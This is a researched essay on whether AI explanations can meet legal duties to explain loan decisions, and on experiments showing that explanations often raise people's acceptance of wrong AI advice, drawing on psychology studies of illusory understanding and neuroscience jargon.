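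The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The bank in the loan example could not meet that requirement with a program that imitates its officers' old rejection letters, however sensible the letters sounded. The explanation must also be concise, so the bank could not provide a printout of every parameter and activation either.

A feature finding alone would fail too. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that a feature for irregular income was active when the model processed her form. This tells her that someone could read the feature from the model's internals, but not whether the model used it to reach "deny". The bank could strengthen the finding by switching the feature off and recording how far the margin between "approve" and "deny" moved. She would then know that something the researchers call "irregular income" counted against her, but not which entries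 on her form had activated it, which she needs to know to correct a mistake or apply again.

An attribution graph would come closer, because it concerns one output and can trace it back to the words on the form. But an unedited graph is the kind of complex technical description that the judges rejected. Someone would have to reduce it to a few sentences, and the quality of the explanation would depend on what they left out. If postcode had counted as much as income but was left out, the bank's letter would be short and readable but would misdescribe the principles the bank had applied.

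The judges' own suggestion needs no interpretability research. The bank can change the income on the form, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. If a higher income would have got her the loan, the bank can tell her so. Since income and postcode might each be enough for a denial, it would also have to try changing them together. Looking inside the model might help the bank choose which combinations to try. If that turned up a signal for race that came from the name of a university, the bank could still test it by changing the university on the form.

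Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right, aimed at decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. It covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including creditworthiness assessments, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not add to this right where other EU law already provides it, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

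The system's role in the procedure depends largely on how the bank works, including whether the loan officer saw the model's recommendation before reading the file, whether she could overrule it, and how often she did. Examining the model's features or circuits would not reveal these facts. The main elements of the decision are closer to what interpretability researchers study, and the word "main" allows an explanation to leave out minor factors.

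The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the company that developed it, so a bank that rents a closed commercial model could not produce a feature finding or an attribution graph unless the developer supplied one.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and those rules include the definition of "high-risk" on which Article 86 depends. Someone refused a loan in the meantime has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under Article 86 if the decision was fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision, it is doubtful whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet.

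Lenders in the United States have a similar duty. They must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, and the official commentary on the rule requires these to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. Amodei had this kind of requirement in mind when he gave mortgages as an example of a field closed to opaque models. These rules explain why a bank would be interested in claims that the black box is open, but none of them mentions features or circuits, and none is evidence that lawmakers had heard such claims.

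### Banks, vendors and a possible buyer

At least one large bank has staff developing methods from interpretability research. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, an October 2026 podcast for the trade publication Risk.net, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts from Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The analysts had already published a 2025 paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, on using such tools with language models in finance. Other risk managers have also heard about their work. No public record shows whether Barclays has approved, rejected or changed any system as a result.

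Monitoring is also easier than explanation. A bank that wants a warning when a model may be going wrong needs a signal that is right often enough to be worth checking, and it can measure how often the signal is right on past cases. It does not need to know why the model denied a particular applicant. A manager who hears that Barclays "uses interpretability" could easily assume that the bank can explain its individual decisions, which is a much stronger claim.

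Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, is a clearer case of a company acting on such research. Goodfire reported in 2025 that Rakuten was using classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information in messages to its AI assistants. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it describes a change in what a customer did. For this purpose, Rakuten only had to read a concept from a model's internals. It could test the classifier on messages in which the personal information was already known, so it didn't have to trust anyone's explanation of how the model worked.

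Other vendors promise more. In February 2026 Guide Labs, an American start-up, released Steerling-8B, a language model it describes as interpretable by design. The company says users can trace any word or part of a word in the output to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. Building a model around named concepts avoids some of the problems of searching for them afterwards. A bank would still want to know how much of each output depends on the named concepts, and whether changing them changes the output as their names suggest. The sales announcement is not evidence that any lender has relied on these claims, or that a regulator has accepted an explanation produced this way.

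The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is good evidence that the research reached someone who can act on it, although Altman, unlike a hospital manager or a judge, can ask OpenAI's own interpretability researchers what they think. The talks may not lead to a deal, and OpenAI could want Goodfire for its staff or tools whatever it thinks of the essay.

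The report dates the talks only to "recent months", so they may have begun before the essay appeared on 15 October. If they did, the company Altman heads was already considering buying the essay's publisher when he publicly praised the essay. Several news stories cited his praise as a sign of the essay's importance.

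## Do explanations make people follow AI when it is wrong?

Besides the rejected applicant, the loan officer who makes the final decision may see an explanation, shown next to the model's recommendation. The bank may hope it will help her notice the model's mistakes. Researchers have often tested whether explanations do this, usually by giving some people an AI system's advice and others the same advice with an explanation, then comparing how often each group follows it.

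### Following good advice and following bad advice

A researcher who counts only how often people follow an AI's advice learns little, because following good advice is sensible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI's incorrect predictions that people accept. Useful reliance is the percentage of its correct predictions that they accept. A bank would want an explanation that lowers overreliance without lowering useful reliance.

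In a hypothetical example, a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, she follows the model in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With an explanation, those rates rise to 90% and 60%. The right answer is always either "approve" or "deny", so she makes an error whenever she rejects a right recommendation or accepts a wrong one.

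| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she rejects | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 8 | 12 |
| Total errors | 24 | 20 |

With the explanation, her accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but she catches only 8 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 12. A bank that measured only accuracy would miss this decline and call the explanation a success. The model would also be 80% accurate without her, so if the bank employs her to improve on the model, she isn't doing that.

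The average also doesn't show which applicants the errors harm. If the model's mistakes are mostly denials of creditworthy people with irregular incomes, the explanation makes those people worse off, because the officer now overrules fewer of those denials. The applicants who gain are those the model judged correctly but the officer used to overrule.

How much harm an average can hide depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right with probability *p*, useful reliance is *U* and overreliance is *O*, the officer's error rate is

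*p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

In the example, useful reliance rises by 10 points and overreliance by 20, which reduces total errors only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the model is right in 60 cases out of 100, these changes would increase her errors from 28 to 30. If it is right in 95, the same gain in useful reliance would reduce her errors from 21 to 14.5 on average, even if she stopped catching the model's mistakes altogether. So as models improve, average accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether people are still checking them.

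Experimenters usually count agreement with the AI as following it. This overstates reliance when people would have given the same answer on their own, so the difference in agreement between groups with and without explanations is generally more informative than either group's level.

### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

In many older experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it improved their results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by using tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, including judging whether a text was positive or negative and answering reading-comprehension questions. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations seemed to make people rely more on the AI's predictions whether they were correct or not, even when humans had written the explanations, and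 performance was no better than with the predictions alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) summarises the same experiment more strongly, as evidence that explanations harmed the performance of human and AI together. On either account, the explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the explanations that chatbots now give by default, a paragraph of supporting detail after the answer. They recruited 308 American adults online and asked each eight obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a response from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers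 didn't tell participants this. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high even in the top row because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have chosen Theta's wrong answer without any help. The effect of the explanation is the change from the top row to the one below it. Agreement rose by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. As in the loan example, participants' accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers went up, from 44.5% to 47.7%, while they accepted more of Theta's mistakes.

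Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, participants wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. In ordinary use, a follow-up question is one of the few ways a person might discover the mistake.

Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is the effect people hope explanations will have. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, although some of that gap may come from careful people being more likely to click. The links in the experiment were all real and relevant, which is not always true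 of a chatbot's links, and fake ones might make a wrong answer look more credible.

Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%. If people kept behaving as they did in this experiment, sources alone would give higher average accuracy when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time, and sources plus an explanation would do better with a more accurate AI. A company with a good model would therefore add the explanation if it wanted the higher average accuracy, even though people would then catch fewer mistakes.

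In three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations, the text contradicted itself. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, so the comparison rests on just three questions, which may have differed in other ways too. But it suggests that some people read explanations closely enough to catch a visible error, and that most people can still accept an answer when the text contradicts it.

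*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that was closer to ordinary work than answering trivia questions for a few dollars. Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written reasons. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if the recommendation came with reasons. For objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the reasons made no significant difference.

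Lane and colleagues have revised the paper since then, and the versions differ somewhat on whether explained advice helped. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, screeners did better with AI advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Screeners were particularly likely to follow explained advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should advance.

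The 2025 abstract reports that screeners with AI advice were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations than screeners without it, so this figure measures the effect of the advice, not of explanations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article about the newer version, gives overall agreement as roughly 75% both with and without explanations, which seems to conflict with the report that explanations increased compliance. Both could be true if the explanations mainly changed which recommendations people followed, with more agreement on rejections and less on passes. A manager watching the overall agreement rate would then see no change while staff turned down more good proposals.

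There is no definitive list of which health start-ups deserve to advance, so "wrong" here means that the expert panel disagreed with the AI. The panel may also have been wrong about some entries, particularly unusual ones. GPT-4 also wrote the reasons itself, and Lane and colleagues point out that such text is a plausible justification and does not describe the model's internal workings. Their result is therefore a warning about fluent justifications more than about explanations in general.

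*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with a milder result. Written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions, but people were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the explanations were. The experiment also found some early evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

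### When checking is cheap

People sometimes reject advice that comes with a reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. They argue that overreliance results from a choice, often an unconscious one, to accept the AI's suggestion rather than check it or work out the answer. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, as with many reading-comprehension questions, it gives people little reason to check the AI.

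Researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people solved 83.5% of the mazes without help, so they had little to gain from blindly following the AI. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

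In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is quick. In the smallest mazes, people could see the answer themselves, so the route saved them little work.

In later studies, the researchers changed the explanations and kept the mazes. Directions written out as "left, up, right, up" contain the same information as a highlighted line, but the reader has to follow them square by square. Other versions made errors more obvious, for example by changing the line's colour after it crossed a wall. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. In a final study, participants put a higher monetary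 value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes. (The abstract gives a total of 731 participants for the five studies, although the numbers for the separate studies add up to more.)

A simplified version of this cost-benefit account can be written as a rule for the loan officer. She checks a recommendation if

*q* × *d* × *v* > *c*

where *q* is how often she expects the model to be wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal a mistake, *v* is what avoiding a mistake is worth to her, and *c* is the effort of checking. Say she expects the model to be wrong one time in five, a check would reveal half of its mistakes, and she would give up 30 minutes to avoid making one. Then a check is worth three minutes to her. If it takes five, she will accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that points her to the right line of the form might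 cut the time to two minutes, and then she will check.

Under the same rule, an explanation can have the opposite effect. If a fluent paragraph convinces her that the model is wrong only one time in 20, she will spend at most 45 seconds on a check, so she will skip even the two-minute one, although the model is no more accurate than before. The results from Vasconcelos's mazes and Kim's trivia questions are therefore consistent, because the explanation mainly made checking easier in the mazes, while in the trivia questions it made the answer seem better supported but gave people no way to test it.

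Money has a similar effect when there are no explanations. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. People with access to it answered more questions and were much more confident, but they were right only about a third as often as people without it. Raising *v* with rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made participants seek and follow the advice less and admit more often that they did not know, but they still admitted it far less often than people who had no AI.

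### Two meanings of "difficult"

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped only when decisions were easy, which seems at first to be the reverse of the maze result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple model suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw which words had influenced it most. This setup is closer than the maze to a heat map on a loan form.

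Zhang and colleagues were careful to separate following the model from happening to agree with it. They selected 14 biographies that the model had got wrong and for which a small group of volunteers, working without AI, had most often chosen a different answer from the model's. They then measured difficulty by how much people disagreed with one another. If *a* is the share of unaided participants who picked the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

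1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is there because, with five professions, the most popular answer must get at least a fifth of the choices. A biography scores 0.2 if 84% of people agreed on the profession, 0.6 if 52% agreed, and 1 if people's choices were spread evenly over all five.

For easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the model's wrong answers less often than people who saw only its answers. They still accepted more wrong answers than people who had no AI advice. The benefit of the highlights shrank as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones, people who saw the highlights agreed with wrong answers more often than people who saw only the model's answers. The evidence that the effect changes with difficulty is moderate, because the change was statistically significant for agreement but not for accuracy, and there were only 14 biographies.

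Difficulty means different things in the two papers. A 50-by-50 maze takes a lot of work, but it has one correct exit, and it is clear whether a wall blocks a route. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers are plausible. If the biography describes someone who teaches at a university and studies mental illness, seeing that the model gave weight to the word "research" won't much help a reader decide between "professor" and "psychologist". In the terms of the loan officer's rule, a highlighted route lowers *c* in a maze, where *d* is high. In an ambiguous biography, *d* is close to zero, so lowering *c* hardly matters.

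One paper reported both results in a third set of experiments. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues tested explanations on abstract visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes the experiments. In one puzzle study, 27 people answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

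In a larger puzzle study with 100 people, participants who read a language model's explanation recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the AI's estimated probability of being right. On the logic questions, however, people who read explanations recovered best from the AI's mistakes. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers, and were the only group to beat the AI, which got about 60% right.

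A likely reason is that readers can test an argument about a logic passage by rereading the passage, but must turn a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes before they can compare it with the puzzle. However, Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation at once, so their results don't show which of these mattered. Each puzzle group had only 20 people, and the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance. Cohen and colleagues also seem to have reconsidered their emphasis, since in August 2026 they replaced the paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", with a much more restrained one about different strategies for different tasks.

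These results best fit the idea that an explanation reduces overreliance when it lets people check the AI's answer with less effort than finding the answer alone, and when they have a reason to check. Zhang and colleagues credit Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld with a similar theory, published in 2023, that explanations help only when they let people verify whether the AI is correct. The idea also fits the MIT Solve experiment, where the AI's reasons increased compliance on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. But only the maze studies deliberately varied the effort of checking. For the other experiments, the idea is a post hoc interpretation, and researchers should test it directly on a task like lending.

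Lending would be a hard case because an explanation can help a loan officer catch a mistake in the input without helping her catch one in the prediction. If the explanation highlights the applicant's income, the officer can compare it with the applicant's payslip and find a missing zero. She cannot check whether the applicant will repay the loan, because nobody will know that for years.

This is also a problem for explanations based on interpretability research. Even if a bank one day had a complete and faithful account of how its model got from the form to "deny", the officer would still need another way to judge whether "deny" was the right answer. None of these experiments showed people features, circuits or attribution graphs. The closest they came was highlighting the words that had influenced a much simpler model, which helped only when people more or less knew the answer already.

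### Experts and serious decisions

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, paid a one-penny bonus for each correct answer. One could reasonably expect a doctor or a credit specialist to be more careful and to know enough to notice a bad explanation.

The evidence so far gives limited support to that expectation. The 12-point effect in the MIT Solve experiment was about the same for the 72 experts as for the 156 other screeners. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which is a looser standard than a medical licence. The studies that Zhang and colleagues cite as showing that explanations increased overreliance include two from medicine, one on clinical decision support and one on choosing antidepressants. Expertise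 ought to help most when it lets a person see the right answer without the AI. An expert judging a scan or patient history on which specialists disagree may be in much the same position as a member of the public judging an ambiguous biography.

Professionals may also use an explanation in place of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, and some linked them to greater trust, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice or how confident they were. However, eye tracking indicated that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown this. It may matter when a plausible explanation accompanies a bad plan, such as one that leaves a ward without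 a night nurse.

According to the cost-benefit account, people should check an AI's answer more when the stakes are higher, and the experiments with payments support this. But the effect depends on the stakes for the person doing the checking. An applicant who is wrongly denied a loan loses the house, but the loan officer may lose nothing, and checking takes time she needs for her other files. Checking is also not worthwhile if it cannot reveal the mistake, however high the stakes. A doctor looking at an ambiguous scan may care a great deal about getting it right and still have nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

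Some designers have tried to make people think before they accept advice. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bansal's participants did worse when they saw the AI's answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves, which suggests that the loan officer should write down her own view first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with ways to make people think first, such as having them wait for the AI's explanation. People followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right, so the bank would again have to decide which kind of error is worse. Asking staff which design they prefer would not settle the matter, because participants in that experiment performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

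## Why does a look inside persuade people who cannot check it?

The explanations that helped people in the maze studies gave them a route to trace. A headline about researchers looking inside a model may reassure a manager even though it gives her nothing she can check. Psychologists have offered several possible reasons. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that didn't involve AI, and some of it has held up much better than the rest.

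### Reasons with nothing in them

The oldest evidence comes from an experiment at a university library's photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

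| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Langer and her co-authors concluded that people often respond to the form of a request, following a script in which they agree if given a reason, and that they consider the content once agreeing would inconvenience them.

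The numbers are fragile because only about 15 people heard each version of the small request. The jump from 60% to 93% means that 14 people agreed instead of nine. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Gelman puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points and finds little support in the data for the idea that an empty reason works better for small favours than for big ones. Valerie Folkes tried other reasons in a similar set-up in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and did not get the same pattern. People complied less when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they were evidently listening to it. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

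Most retellings dropped that "sometimes". Gelman cites a paper in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any request in the form of an explanation. But three-quarters of them refused the big favour when the reason was empty.

On Langer's account, an empty reason should do little to win a favour as big as choosing a model for mortgage decisions. It might do more with a busy loan officer, because it takes her effort to refuse a recommendation but none to accept it.

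Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people in Germany, all with an IT background, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On most of the trust questions, the typical answer was "neutral" without explanations and "agree" or better with either kind. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, compared with nobody in the group without them.

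That looks like an effect on reliance as well as trust, but groups of ten are too small to rule out chance. The supposedly empty text also told people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been persuaded by that promise rather than by the word "because". Many popular accounts also offer something closer to an unsupported promise than to an empty explanation.

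Other experiments with AI have found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, fewer people followed an AI's guesses about which songs had done well in the Eurovision Song Contest if they were given plausible but unfaithful explanations than if they were given none. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition tested. Whether an explanation looks sensible may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

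The amount of detail seems to matter too. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises a 2016 experiment by Kizilcec on a grading algorithm. A description of the grading procedure tended to raise people's trust, while details of the calculation lowered it. Popular accounts of interpretability mostly describe a method in general terms and leave out the numbers, which is the level of detail that raised trust in the experiment.

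### The feeling of understanding

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. The paper *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil showed this. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

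One reason may be that the word "how" is ambiguous. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with a phone. A bank manager who has used a chatbot for a year knows a good deal about what it does, and a news story about features and circuits gives her names for some of its parts. She could easily mistake the combination for knowledge of the mechanism.

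Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes people's overconfidence about unrelated things. This suggests that a buyer could take a simple precaution before a vendor's presentation by writing down how a familiar device, such as a toilet, works.

These experiments concern what people think they know, whereas a popular account mostly tells them what somebody else knows. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested that situation in 2016. They described invented natural phenomena, telling some people that scientists understood them and others that scientists did not yet. Nobody got an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when scientists supposedly had one, though not when the scientists were keeping it secret. Like the explanations that were not secret, a research paper on an AI company's website is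 available even to a manager who will never open it.

The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also conjectures that the illusion of understanding may grow when people believe that a source's shallow explanation is deep.

### Irrelevant brain science

Interpretability researchers often borrow the vocabulary of neuroscience, and psychologists have tested how that vocabulary affects readers. Weisberg and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of its items, about people's tendency to assume that others know what they know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some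 participants read these explanations with an added sentence that attributed the tendency to frontal lobe circuitry seen in brain scans but explained nothing further.

All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding the brain sentence raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts, who gave good explanations lower ratings when the sentence was included.

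This finding has held up better than the photocopier one. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the test on bad explanations five times. When they pooled their results with the original, the brain sentence produced a gain of 0.40 points on a 7-point scale. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, by Bennett and McLaughlin, that found a mild effect among laypeople. In an online study of 430 people by Väth's team, the brain sentence mostly swayed less expert readers. Readers at every level of expertise still preferred good explanations to bad ones, although by a surprisingly small margin.

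The effect does not appear everywhere. Väth and colleagues also report ratings by 887 biology and biochemistry students, collected in lectures between 2008 and 2022 on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's.

Some of the appeal may come from length. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that people found longer explanations more satisfying, though Väth and colleagues note that several studies have ruled out length as the whole cause. In another study, extra neuroscience made articles about education more convincing, but the British Psychological Society objected that the extra material also made the articles longer and added pictures.

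People also prefer explanations that add a label for the phenomenon, even a vacuous one, according to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. A feature's name could easily be a vacuous label. Suppose the bank writes that its model denied a loan because a "high default risk" feature was active. If researchers chose that name because the feature is active whenever the model denies a loan, the letter only restates the denial, as Weisberg's bad explanations restated their findings. The technical term may still make the explanation more satisfying.

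### The dispute over brain pictures

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) suspected that pictures were especially persuasive. They gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain research, each with a flaw in its reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves maths skills because both activities used the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning somewhat higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with a less familiar kind of coloured map of brain activity. The brain image did slightly better, but the difference was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

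In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image with it agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. For half of the students, the article ended with a researcher criticizing that conclusion. The criticism lowered their opinion of the headline but did not significantly change how much they agreed with the conclusion. This suggests that a caveat in the last paragraph may not undo a strong claim.

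Michael and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results and noticed that other scholars were exaggerating them. They repeated the BBC experiment ten times with 1,971 people in all. In their data and the original data combined, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a 4-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original data alone. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments but did find one in a fifth, in which people could compare brain images directly with other pictures of brain data. Newspaper readers rarely get to make that comparison.

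Words seem to persuade readers more than pictures do. In Munoz (2013), the researcher Cayce Hook says that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of the images. Michael and colleagues suggest that the BBC article's text about brain scans might already have swayed readers, leaving little for a picture to add. Across the wider research, irrelevant neuroscience has also increased readers' satisfaction with an explanation more than their agreement with a conclusion, so readers can feel much better informed without changing their minds.

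### Microscopes and MRI scans

If these results carry over to AI, the colourful circuit diagram in a company's post does less to persuade readers than the words around it. Anthropic's 2025 tools show researchers a second model's approximation of the activations, with labels that people or other models have added. Anthropic calls these tools a "microscope", which suggests that researchers are seeing the original model itself, enlarged.

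"MRI for AI" sounds just as direct, although functional MRI, the kind that produces pictures of brain activity, measures changes in blood oxygen. McCabe and Castel point this out and doubt that lay readers know it. Readers who did know would find the comparison helpful, because it describes an indirect measurement that specialists have to interpret. The phrase "what the model was thinking" mentions no instrument and implies that readers will learn the model's reasons.

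Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these phrases persuades people, though the neuroscience results make it plausible. The brain sentence in Weisberg's study was deliberately irrelevant, whereas a finding about a model's internals can help explain why the model produced an output. A manager may therefore have good reason to find such research reassuring, but she is making a mistake if she finds it equally reassuring whether the researchers found a concept inside the model or showed what caused a particular decision.

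### Does training help?

Weisberg's experts presumably resisted the sentence about the brain because they knew what brain scans can show. Even people who work with data professionally may lack the equivalent knowledge of AI. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use common interpretability tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. A manager who asks her data team whether an explanation tool is sound may therefore get a confident answer from people who misread its charts.

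Experience can even make people more responsive to form. Langer and her co-authors mailed a pointless questionnaire to doctors in Manhattan. Eleven of 20 doctors returned it when the cover letter took a familiar form, such as a signed request, compared with six of 19 when it took an odd one, such as a signed demand. People chosen at random from the telephone directory showed no such preference. The samples are tiny, but a bank's compliance officer, who reads vendors' documents all week, is in roughly the same position as the doctors.

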